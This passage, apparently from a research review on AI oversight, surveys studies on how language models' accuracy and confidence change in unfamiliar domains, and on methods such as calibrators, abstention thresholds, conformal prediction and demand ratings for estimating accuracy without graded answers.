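The gap almost disappeared for GPT-5.4. Models that scored nearly the same on familiar work differed by up to 88 points on unfamiliar work, and an overseer could not have predicted these differences from their familiar-task scores.

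The two best models often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. When Sharma and colleagues banned this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Opus 4.6 solved 27. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on what the test allows.

### Whether a gap shows pattern-matching

A large gap could mean that a model has only memorized the familiar form, or that it is competent but needs extra steps or practice with the changed one. Wu and colleagues, for example, asked models for notes from famous tunes in unusual keys. A musician might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step and another chance of error. Practice matters too, as the 16 worked examples in base 9 showed. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports a similar effect with ciphers, where prompts that set out a strategy helped most with the less common shifts.

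People also do worse with unfamiliar material. *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogies, cautions that a child may score low because they don't know the things being compared, rather than because they find analogy difficult. Wu and colleagues expect people to do worse on altered tasks under time pressure but think they could manage them with enough time. They didn't test this, so we don't know how much of GPT-4's 60-point gap a person would share.

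A small gap is also ambiguous. Wu and colleagues published their questions in 2023, so later models may have trained on base 9 addition. Sharma and Chopra chose their programming languages partly to avoid this problem, since developers have little commercial reason to train models on them. GitHub listed about 685,000 code projects under Python and 11 under Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays.

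Success with one kind of change may not carry over to another. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that arithmetic in base 9 only requires a model to follow a stated rule, while other problems require it to infer a hidden fact from what happened and then work out what would have happened under different conditions. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 93% when it only had to apply a change and 69% when it had to infer a hidden fact first.

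Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Models that did better on the familiar tasks usually did better on the altered ones, which would be surprising if they had only memorized the familiar answers. But as the sums got longer, accuracy fell much less in base 10 than in other bases, which suggests some memorization. Mancoridis and colleagues see a difference in kind, because the errors they found don't fit any human misunderstanding. An overseer who tests a model with an exam designed for people could therefore see it pass and then fail elsewhere.

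An overseer can often set this dispute aside. The company needs to know whether the model will stay accurate under the changes that real contracts bring, and its lawyers can test that by altering questions they have already graded. If the model passes by translating everything into a familiar form, its answers are still right. But the lawyers can test only the changes they think of, and a sound theory of how the model works might predict failures they hadn't imagined.

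In 2026 AI models found proofs for open problems in mathematics, which rules out the strongest version of the pattern-matching claim, that models only repeat known answers. Khaitan and colleagues, for example, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis, and it settled some of them. But it chose them by predicting which ones it could settle, and success on those doesn't show how reliable a model is on chemistry questions that nobody checks.

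### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

Most of these studies measured only accuracy, but *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) also measured confidence. Yu and Zhou replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2 in cause-and-effect questions that supply all the necessary probabilities. On questions about the effect of an intervention, the average accuracy of five small open models fell from 62% to 54%. Nine larger models, some from 2025 and 2026, lost almost as much. The drop nearly vanished on questions whose original terms were already made-up words.

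Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in questions that depend on common sense on two other benchmarks, and found much bigger drops, of up to 30 points on average. Replacing the nouns removes information that anyone would need to answer the questions.

In the five small models, token-based confidence fell two to five times as much on questions that a model got right only in their original form as on questions it got right in both forms. For Qwen2.5 14B, it fell by 13.5 points on the first group and 2.5 points on the second. This suggests that confidence partly reflects the errors that the changes cause. Part of the difference is expected, though, because a yes-or-no answer flips only when its probability moves toward the other option, while the probability of an answer that stays right can move either way. The models' accuracy on the altered questions was also close to chance, so the result may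 not apply to stronger models.

The results for image classifiers are less encouraging. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested them on new varieties of familiar categories, much as one might train a model to recognize dogs using some breeds and test it on others. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three of the four datasets, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, so a confidence threshold that accepted the same share of answers let through far more errors.

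The o1 model produced far more hidden reasoning on rare ciphers and acronyms than on common ones, even where its accuracy was almost the same. An overseer might therefore also use extra reasoning as a sign that a task is unfamiliar, but in these cases most of the flagged answers would have been correct.

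## Experiments on abstaining when the domain changes

A confidence threshold set using contract law questions may let through many more errors in organic chemistry. Researchers have measured this problem and tried to fix it by adjusting the model's confidence scores or the threshold.

### A calibrator trained on a second domain

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran the first experiment of this kind with a language model. They trained BERT, an early model, on SQuAD, where the model answers questions by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. They then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, some of which use news articles or web snippets instead. BERT answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18 to 48% of questions from the other datasets, depending on the dataset.

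BERT's probabilities were lower on the unfamiliar datasets, but not low enough to match its accuracy there. Answers it gave a probability of 60% were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere. Any single threshold therefore rejected too many SQuAD answers and accepted too many from the other datasets.

To correct this, Kamath and colleagues added a calibrator, a separate program that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It uses only seven numbers: the lengths of the passage and answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 graded answers from SQuAD and 1,600 from a second dataset, then tested it on a mix of SQuAD and a third dataset not used in training. The table gives averages over all 20 choices of second and third dataset.

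| Confidence measure | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48% | 21% |
| The same, with BERT also trained on the second dataset | 52% | 23% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 54% | 27% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second dataset | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 75% | 67% |

The calibrator raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 48% to 56%. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD already reached 54%, so most of the gain came from combining the seven numbers, and the second dataset added 2 or 3 points.

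The second dataset helped because SQuAD contains few examples where BERT's probabilities are far too high. With some examples from the second dataset, the calibrator can learn which features accompany misleading probabilities and how much to discount those probabilities. Passage length was an important feature because it differs a lot between datasets. Without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56% to 52%.

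The calibrator's training carried over best between similar datasets. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use web snippets, and training on either one helped with the other. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several pieces of information. By analogy, graded biology answers might help the company with chemistry more than graded history answers would, but neither may help if the chemistry questions need a different kind of reasoning.

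Accuracy is 80% overall but differs greatly between the domains. The next table shows each domain separately, with coverage calculated from the published shares of accepted answers.

| Confidence measure and overall accuracy | SQuAD: coverage / accuracy | New dataset: coverage / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability, 80% | 59% / 92% | 37% / 58% |
| Calibrator, 80% | 76% / 89% | 36% / 60% |
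| BERT's own probability, 90% | 29% / 97% | 14% / 71% |
| Calibrator, 90% | 46% / 94% | 13% / 72% |

Nearly all of the calibrator's extra coverage was on SQuAD. On the new dataset, coverage and accuracy hardly changed, and 40% of the accepted answers were still wrong. But the grading was strict. The researchers read 100 of the most confident errors on TriviaQA and found that 62 were acceptable answers that differed from the answer key only in wording or in where they began and ended.

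When every test question came from a single dataset, the calibrator was barely better than BERT's own probability. It had mainly learned to treat answers to SQuAD questions differently from answers to questions from other datasets. A company that asked only chemistry questions would gain little from it.

Rejecting unfamiliar questions worked worse. A program trained to recognize questions from outside SQuAD reached only 38% coverage at 80% accuracy, because BERT got many of those questions right. Training BERT on questions that the passage doesn't answer made almost no difference. Learning to spot unanswerable questions doesn't necessarily teach a model which answerable ones it will get wrong.

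### Predicting a precision curve from ungraded questions

Li and colleagues looked for the right threshold for each domain instead of trying to improve the confidence score. LLaMA-65B was overconfident in some MMLU subjects and underconfident in others, so a single threshold chosen for the whole test is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

Their main tool is the precision curve, which gives the accuracy of all answers above each confidence threshold c:

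$$\text{prec}(c) = \frac{\text{right answers with confidence above } c}{\text{all answers with confidence above } c}$$

Accuracy on the accepted answers is one minus the selective risk. If this accuracy reaches 90% for chemistry at a confidence threshold of 0.7, a company that tolerates 10% errors can accept every chemistry answer with confidence above 0.7.

A calibration curve depends on how the researcher groups answers into bins, but a precision curve needs no bins. It also contains enough information to recover the accuracy between any two confidence levels l and r. With n(c) for the number of answers above c:

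$$\text{acc}(l,r) = \frac{\text{prec}(l)\,n(l) - \text{prec}(r)\,n(r)}{n(l) - n(r)}$$

For example, suppose 100 answers have a confidence above 0.5 and 80 of them (80%) are right, while 60 of those 100 have a confidence above 0.8 and 54 of them (90%) are right. The other 40 answers, with confidence between 0.5 and 0.8, include 80 − 54 = 26 right ones, an accuracy of 65%.

A precision curve normally requires graded answers, but Li and colleagues trained a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, to predict the curve from 20 ungraded questions. They created 20,000 "slices" by mixing subjects in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history, and calculated each slice's true curve from graded answers. In training, they penalized overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates, because overestimates let wrong answers through. The resulting recalibrator estimates which subjects the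 20 questions come from and adjusts for how well the main model does in them.

The next table shows results for Google's PaLM2-Large on 2,000 new slices, with a target accuracy of 90%. Recall is the share of correct answers that pass the threshold.

| Source of the threshold | Slices that met the target | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One curve for all the questions | 64% | 88% |
| Average of the subjects' curves | 78% | 84% |
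| Curve from 20 graded questions | 47% | 86% |
| Recalibrator, from 20 ungraded questions | 85% | 80% |
| True curve of the slice | 100% | 85% |

The recalibrator did much better with 20 ungraded questions than the ordinary method did with 20 graded ones. Twenty grades are too few to estimate an error rate near 10% well, whereas the recalibrator had learned from all the graded answers in its training. Its advantage over a simple average of the subjects' curves was smaller, and for the less accurate LLaMA-30B, the average met the target on 72% of slices and the recalibrator on 68%.

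These slices were new mixtures of familiar subjects. Li and colleagues ran a harder test on XNLI, a dataset for judging whether one statement follows from another, with ten kinds of text in 15 languages. They kept 10 of the 150 combinations of language and text type out of training. On slices made from the excluded combinations, the recalibrator met the 90% target 74% of the time, compared with 63% for a single curve. Even these domains were probably not entirely new, because training could have included the same languages and kinds of text in other combinations.

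The researchers counted success separately for each slice, so a good result on one couldn't hide a failure on another. But the success rate doesn't show how far the failing slices missed the target.

### Giving more weight to similar questions

Ungraded questions from the new domain can also help to adjust the answer sets of conformal prediction. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, give more weight to graded questions that resemble the new domain. They train a classifier to tell the two domains apart, and a law question that looks to the classifier like chemistry gets a high weight w. Its share of the total is

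$$\pi_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j + \lambda}$$

where λ, the largest of the weights, stands for the new question. Nobody knows the answer to that question, so the method treats it as the worst possible case.

Suppose the company has 1,000 graded law questions. Five resemble chemistry and have a weight of 1 each, and the other 995 have a weight of 0.001 each. The weights add up to about 6, so λ's share is one seventh, or 14%. With a 90% target, the method can leave out an answer only if the worst case has a share of 10% or less. Since 14% is above that limit, the method would include every possible answer, which is useless to the company but doesn't give false assurance.

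Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on 17 MMLU subjects, using graded answers from one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With the standard method, every model had pairs where the sets contained the right answer well under 90% of the time, and several models fell below 90% on more than half their pairs. The weights raised the median rate for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest. They also made the sets somewhat larger, and some pairs stayed below 90%.

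This experiment is a stricter test of new domains than most because it used no graded answers from the test subject and its results show each pair separately. However, all the subjects came from one multiple-choice benchmark.

The method relies on similar questions having similar error rates. If the model does worse on chemistry questions than on the law questions they resemble, the weights can't correct for it. The method also produces sets of answers, so the company still needs a rule for when to abstain. Suppose it accepts an answer only when the set contains no others, which is true for half the questions. If 10% of all the sets miss the right answer, and all of those are single-answer sets, 20% of the accepted answers are wrong.

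### Training a model to rank its answers

A developer can instead train the model itself to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Their method ranks a batch of N answers by stated confidence, from the least confident (r = 1) to the most confident (r = N). A right answer gains the following amount, and a wrong one loses it:

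$$\alpha_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{1}{N-j+1}$$

In a batch of five answers, the stakes are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28, so a confident error lowers the reward far more than a hesitant one. The reward depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't directly encourage calibration.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B either on a version of HotpotQA or on mathematics, then tested it on other datasets, including trivia and graduate-level science. The table shows the accuracy of the 10% of answers with the highest confidence.

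| Reward in training | HotpotQA training: same domain / others | Mathematics training: same domain / others |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.0% / 59.1% | 58.9% / 54.7% |
| Right answers | 45.5% / 52.6% | 72.2% / 46.4% |
| Right answers and calibration | 53.5% / 53.5% | 76.7% / 57.3% |
| Ranking | 66.0% / 62.0% | 78.8% / 58.5% |

The ranking reward gave the best results everywhere, but it improved on the untrained model by about 20 points in the training domain and only 3 or 4 points in others. Rewarding correctness alone made the model's most confident answers in other domains less accurate than before training. The results for other domains are averages over five or six datasets that were not used in this training, and the paper also plots a risk-coverage curve for each dataset.

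The researchers then tested the HotpotQA-trained models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. Without abstaining, the models got 57 to 59% right. Their training had not covered medicine, but the researchers set the threshold for accepting answers using 1,272 graded MedQA questions. On another 1,273 questions, the model trained to rank its answers accepted 3.0% and got 78.9% of those right (30 of 38). The model trained for calibration missed the target, with 72.2% right (13 of 18), though one more right answer would have put it above 75%. These numbers are too small to show that either model reliably meets or misses the target.

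### Correcting confidence in known domains

An overseer who can't retrain a model can still correct its confidence scores with multicalibration. Detommaso and colleagues tried it on four open models and reported the squared calibration error for each of 16 MMLU topics. In law, the average error fell from 0.126 to 0.009, which means the typical gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about 36 points to about 9. In science, the average squared error fell from 0.092 to 0.006.

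A single formula for all questions did almost as well, with errors of 0.010 in law and 0.008 in science. Multicalibration was better than it in every topic, but often only slightly. The models' confidence was evidently wrong in much the same way across topics, so a correction learned from law might have helped in science too. The study didn't test this, because the graded questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions. It also doesn't report how many wrong answers would pass a given threshold in each topic.

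### Meeting an error target without a change of domain

Some recent experiments set and test the abstention threshold on questions from the same dataset, so they don't test how a method performs in a new domain. They do show that meeting an error target can be hard even in a familiar domain.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on trivia and two medical datasets. One of their confidence measures, semantic entropy, samples ten answers to each question and measures how much their meanings vary. It fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They therefore combined it with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be right. The combination usually worked better. On biomedical questions, entropy-based measures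 alone couldn't get Ministral 8B's error rate below 15% while letting it answer a useful share of the questions, but adding the probe did.

The experiments also measured how far the actual error rate was from the target, for targets between 5% and 30%. With semantic entropy alone, the average difference was 8 percentage points on trivia, 11 on the biomedical dataset BioASQ and 41 on MedicalQA, where the models got only 17 to 23% of questions right.

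The last figure overstates how many errors an overseer would have accepted. When a threshold rejects every question, the study calculates the error rate as if the model had answered them all. Gemma 3 4B got 83% of MedicalQA questions wrong, and with almost every method its error rate differed from the target by 66 points. Rejecting every question would produce almost exactly this gap, since the average target was about 17.5%. Reporting each dataset separately makes this visible.

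*I-CALM* lets the model decide when to abstain, guided by the prompt. The prompt has the model state its confidence and sets a payoff of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. By Chow's rule, answering is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%. The prompt also lists principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions in PopQA, a dataset about little-known facts, and got 36% of those wrong. If it had applied this rule with calibrated confidence, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong. When the researchers made it guess at the questions it had declined, they found that it had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones.

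For GPT-5 mini, an ordinary threshold on stated confidence did slightly better than the prompt at the same coverage, with 32% wrong, but it did worse for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B. A simpler instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain made Llama 3 8B decline nearly every question.

The company could use such a prompt for chemistry immediately, because the prompt doesn't require graded answers. But the two main test sets, PopQA and SimpleQA-Verified, both cover general facts, and the main results give only one error rate for each model and dataset. Those results don't show whether a model follows the instructions as well in its weak subjects as in its strong ones.

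### The cost of a separate threshold for each domain

The figures from Kamath and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many questions a model could answer if an overseer required 80% accuracy in each domain instead of 80% overall. BERT was right on 81% of SQuAD questions without abstaining, so it could answer all of them, up from 76% with the shared threshold. On the new dataset, it answered 36% of questions with the shared threshold. The stricter threshold cut this to 13%, but accuracy was still only 72%, so reaching 80% would probably mean answering even fewer.

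Overall coverage would then be between 50% and 56%, close to the 56% with a shared threshold. But someone who asked only about the new domain would get answers to fewer than one in seven questions, instead of more than one in three. About 20% of those answers would be wrong, down from 40%.

Some recall is lost because the right threshold is unknown. In the PaLM2-Large experiment, replacing the single curve with each slice's true curve lowered recall by only 3 points, from 88% to 85%. The recalibrator, which had to estimate the curves and did so conservatively, lowered it by another 5 points. For LLaMA-65B, using the true curves did not lower recall, while the recalibrator lowered it by 12 points, from 51% to 39%, although it raised the share of slices that met the target from 59% to 89%. Graded answers from the domain would reduce this part of the loss.

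Grading more questions can't make up for confidence that ranks answers poorly. On MedQA, the threshold came from more than a thousand graded medical questions, but even the best model left 97% of the test questions for a person to answer.

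## Predicting accuracy in a domain without graded answers

If the company can't find a chemist to grade even a small sample, it has to estimate the model's overall accuracy in chemistry from the model's results in contract law and perhaps a few other subjects. The simplest option is to ask someone who has used the model for a while.

### What people infer from the answers they have seen

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people predict a language model's accuracy. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including all the MMLU subjects.

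In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most pairs didn't change the participant's estimate. To study the changes, the researchers trained BERT to predict which pairs would cause a change and used its predictions to choose most of the later pairs. Because of this selection, the 18,972 examples they collected show what kind of evidence changes people's minds, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

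The changes were fairly predictable. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted with an AUROC of 0.81 whether most participants would revise their estimates, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the model's first answer was right. Errors had more influence than successes. On random pairs, BERT's average predicted probability of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

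Such guesses can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After trying the first model, a person gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. After trying the second, the person decides it is good at all mathematics and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. The second model can answer everything the first can, but a third of its answers are wrong.

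To look for this effect in eight real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate what a person would believe after seeing one of a model's answers. They compared that belief with the model's actual result on another question. If b is the believed chance of a right answer and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

$$y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where α is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. By Chow's rule, a person with these priorities would use the model only when b is above α/(1+α). The researchers scaled the totals so that a perfect score is 1. The next table shows three of the models.

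| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at a threshold of 50% and the worst at 99%. But the scores at 99% differ very little and come from only 500 sampled pairs. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in a model on the questions it gets wrong, and this confidence was a little over 60% for every model. The scaling also removes nearly all the credit for making fewer errors. The result therefore suggests that people would trust GPT-4 slightly more than the smaller models on questions the model gets wrong, but not that they would receive more wrong answers from GPT-4.

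A second study from 2024, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The newer models were more accurate overall but still failed on some questions that people considered easy. People could not rely on the answers without checking them at any level of difficulty. The older models often avoided hard questions, whereas the newer ones tended to give plausible wrong answers, which people frequently failed to recognize as wrong.

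The second of these problems has since become less widespread, as the low hallucination rates of the two Gemini 4 models on AA-Omniscience show. But models now vary greatly in how readily they abstain, so a user's experience with one may not predict how another behaves.

People also judge a model by how it writes. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants trusted longer explanations more but were no better at spotting errors. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express more doubt where the model's internal confidence was low, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This would help in chemistry only if the model's internal confidence is informative there, which the company can't check without graded answers.

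### Rating what each question demands

A question that looks easy to a person may still require something the model lacks. To make such requirements explicit, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question from 0 to 5, where 5 includes anything higher. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. A separate rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

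GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five of the researchers on a sample. Fifteen models then answered the questions. For each rubric, the researchers plotted a model's accuracy against the demand level, leaving out questions that were more demanding on another rubric. They defined the model's ability as the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in knowledge of natural science is 4.3.

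Unlike average accuracy, a model's ability score doesn't depend much on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the natural science questions right. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would push its accuracy below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. A difference in ability between two subjects is therefore better evidence of a real weakness than an accuracy gap, if the ratings are comparable across subjects.

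The supplement to the version of the paper that Nature published in 2026 gives a simple formula for predicting success. For each rubric, it subtracts the demand d from the ability a and converts the difference x into a probability with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With an ability of 4.3, this gives 79% for a demand of 3 and 33% for a demand of 5. The formula then combines the 18 probabilities with g, the chance of guessing correctly:

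$$S = \left[\frac{1}{19}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r + g^r\right)\right]^{1/r}$$

Zhou and colleagues got the best ranking of questions with r = 0.25, which gives low probabilities more influence than an ordinary average would.

Suppose a chemistry question with four options requires level 5 knowledge of natural science. The model's ability exceeds the demand by two levels in logical reasoning and by four levels on each of the other 16 rubrics. The probabilities are then 33% for natural science, 88% for logical reasoning and 98% for each of the others. With a guessing chance of 25%, S is 87%. If the question required only level 3 knowledge, S would be 91%. The prediction barely changes because one large demand has little effect on S when there are many small ones, even though the missing knowledge could easily be enough to make the model fail.

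The main predictor can avoid this problem. It is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the researchers trained one for each model on that model's graded answers. The forest can learn which demands matter and when one high demand is enough to cause failure. The researchers compared it with two predictors that use the text of the question instead of the ratings. One was a random forest that received an average of numerical codes for the question's words. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained further to predict success.

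The next table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. For the second and third rows, the researchers left whole tasks or benchmarks out of the training.

| Test questions | Ratings: AUROC / ECE | Word codes: AUROC / ECE | Trained Llama: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| New tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
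| New benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings and the trained Llama ranked questions equally well. On new benchmarks, the ratings did clearly better, while the word codes did no better than chance. Once GPT-4o had produced the ratings, training with them took about 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama version. People appear to do much worse than either. Zhou and colleagues cite a test by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance.

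Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an announcement of the Nature paper, reports that the method predicts success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. On the full set of questions, predicting that the model always answers correctly would have been right about 71% of the time for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama. The 88% probably overstates the method's accuracy in an unfamiliar domain. In the preprint, AUROC was lower on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, falling from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, from 0.87 to 0.82 for Llama, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. The researchers suggest that the battery has too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail, and most current models are much stronger than o1.

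Some of the predictive power has nothing to do with subject matter. A predictor using only ratings of how unusual, long and guessable a question was had an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. The other 16 ratings alone reached 0.83 and 0.73. The full set therefore does more than identify easy formats, but a company that asks only open questions of similar length would lose some of the predictive power.

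The company could use this method without a chemist. It would run its model on the public questions, which already have answers and ratings, and train a predictor on the results. GPT-4o would then rate the company's chemistry questions, and the predictor would use those ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering each one correctly. The average of these chances would be the estimated accuracy. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gives nearly the same ability profiles as the full set. *Scales++* (2025) also uses similar ratings to choose a small set of test questions.

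These predictions may be less dependable than the calibration results make them look. The published tables give one calibration error per model, so an overestimate on one withheld benchmark could offset an underestimate on another. The researchers also removed questions that seemed ambiguous or subjective, and those on which two grading models disagreed, but employees will ask some chemistry questions of these kinds at work.

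### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Another approach uses the model's confidence in its ungraded answers. In the first section, the company assumed that its model was equally overconfident in law and chemistry. Under that assumption, the estimated accuracy in chemistry is the accuracy in law minus the drop in average confidence from law to chemistry. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) compared this estimate with their own method, average thresholded confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*.

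The method picks a confidence threshold so that the share of graded answers above it equals the share that are correct. If the model gets 90% of law questions right, the company finds the threshold that 90% of the law answers exceed, say 0.62. It then counts how many chemistry answers exceed 0.62. If 70% do, the estimated accuracy in chemistry is 70%. For this estimate to be right, the share of answers above the threshold has to match the accuracy in both domains, but the answers above it don't all have to be correct.

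Garg and colleagues tested the methods mainly on image classifiers, along with some text classifiers. The table shows the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after a standard recalibration on the original data. The method in the third column uses the rate at which two models disagree as its estimate of the error rate.

| Original data and change | Drop in average confidence | Disagreement between two models | Average thresholded confidence |
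|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews, natural changes | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Handwritten digits, other digit collections | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, familiar varieties | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new varieties | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new varieties | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Average thresholded confidence was the best method in every row, but its error grew when the pictures showed new varieties of the familiar categories. On the four datasets of this kind, its accuracy estimates were off by 7 to 18 points. If a model is right half the time, estimating its accuracy by grading about 35 random answers gives an average error of 7 points, and grading five gives about 19. A chemist who spent an afternoon grading about 35 answers could therefore match or beat the method's estimates.

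The method would also fail for model Y from the first section, because its chemistry answers would probably exceed the threshold nearly as often as its law answers.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can predict accuracy under every kind of change between domains. Even perfect knowledge of the old domain and unlimited ungraded questions from the new one are not enough to determine accuracy in the new domain without an assumption that specifies how the right answers relate to the questions.

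In an invented example, a program calls a patient ill if a scan is cloudy and well if it is clear. At one hospital, 45 of the 50 patients with cloudy scans are ill, and so are 15 of the 50 with clear scans. The program is therefore wrong about 20 of the 100 patients, 5 with cloudy scans and 15 with clear ones. At a second hospital, only 25 of 100 scans are cloudy, and nobody knows which patients are ill.

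If a cloudy scan means the same at both hospitals, the program is wrong about 10% of the cloudy scans and 30% of the clear ones, or 25 patients in all. Statisticians call this assumption covariate shift. But the illness might instead be rarer at the second hospital and look the same on scans when it occurs, which statisticians call label shift. Then 20 patients are ill and 5 of them have clear scans, while 10 of the 80 healthy patients have cloudy ones, so the program is wrong about 15 patients. We can't tell from the scans alone whether the error rate is 25% or 15%.

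The company faces greater uncertainty because covariate shift also requires the new questions to fall within the range of the old ones, and few questions about organic chemistry resemble any question about contracts.

### Agreement between models

If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement column in the table goes further by using the rate of disagreement as the error rate. The two models in each pair were trained on the same data but with different random choices.

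*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a more flexible method that compares many models. For many collections of neural networks, accuracy in a new domain rises linearly with accuracy in the old one. When this happens, the rate at which pairs of models agree in the new domain also tends to rise linearly with their agreement rate in the old one, with almost the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement doesn't require graded answers, so an overseer can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a model's accuracy in the new domain from its accuracy in the old one.

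Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of law answers and 70% of chemistry answers, and another pair agrees on 80% and 55%. The line through these points has a slope of 1.5:

$$\text{chemistry} = 1.5 \times \text{law} - 65$$

A model with 88% accuracy in law would then have an estimated accuracy of 67% in chemistry. In practice, the overseer would use many pairs and check that they fall near a line, though this check can't directly confirm that accuracy in chemistry follows the same line. The paper reports that its estimates beat earlier methods over a wide range of networks and datasets, but it doesn't claim the pattern is universal.

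Errors that models share can defeat both methods. Let E be the first model's error rate and D the rate of disagreement. Sorting the questions by which model is right gives

$$E - D = P(\text{same wrong answer}) - P(\text{only the first model is right})$$

The rate at which two models disagree equals a model's error rate only if that model is right alone as often as both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models answer 100 chemistry questions. Both are right on 45, each is right alone on 5, and they give the same wrong answer to 40 and different wrong answers to 5. They disagree on 15 questions, which suggests an accuracy of 85%, but each model is only 50% accurate.

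The line method works only if agreement and accuracy change in the same way between domains, though they don't have to be equal. If two models share few errors in law and many in chemistry, their agreement may stay high in chemistry while their accuracy falls. The accuracy estimate for chemistry will then be too high.

Language models learn from much of the same public text, so a common mistake about a reaction could appear in several models' answers. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Siska and colleagues in which language models' results on benchmark questions were correlated, partly because the models shared failure points. The company would therefore gain less from asking a second model than from asking an independent chemist, even if both were equally accurate.

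### How far the tests went beyond the graded domains

Garg and colleagues tested image and text classifiers whose categories stayed the same after each change in the data. Going from familiar animals to new varieties of them is a much smaller step than going from contract law to organic chemistry.

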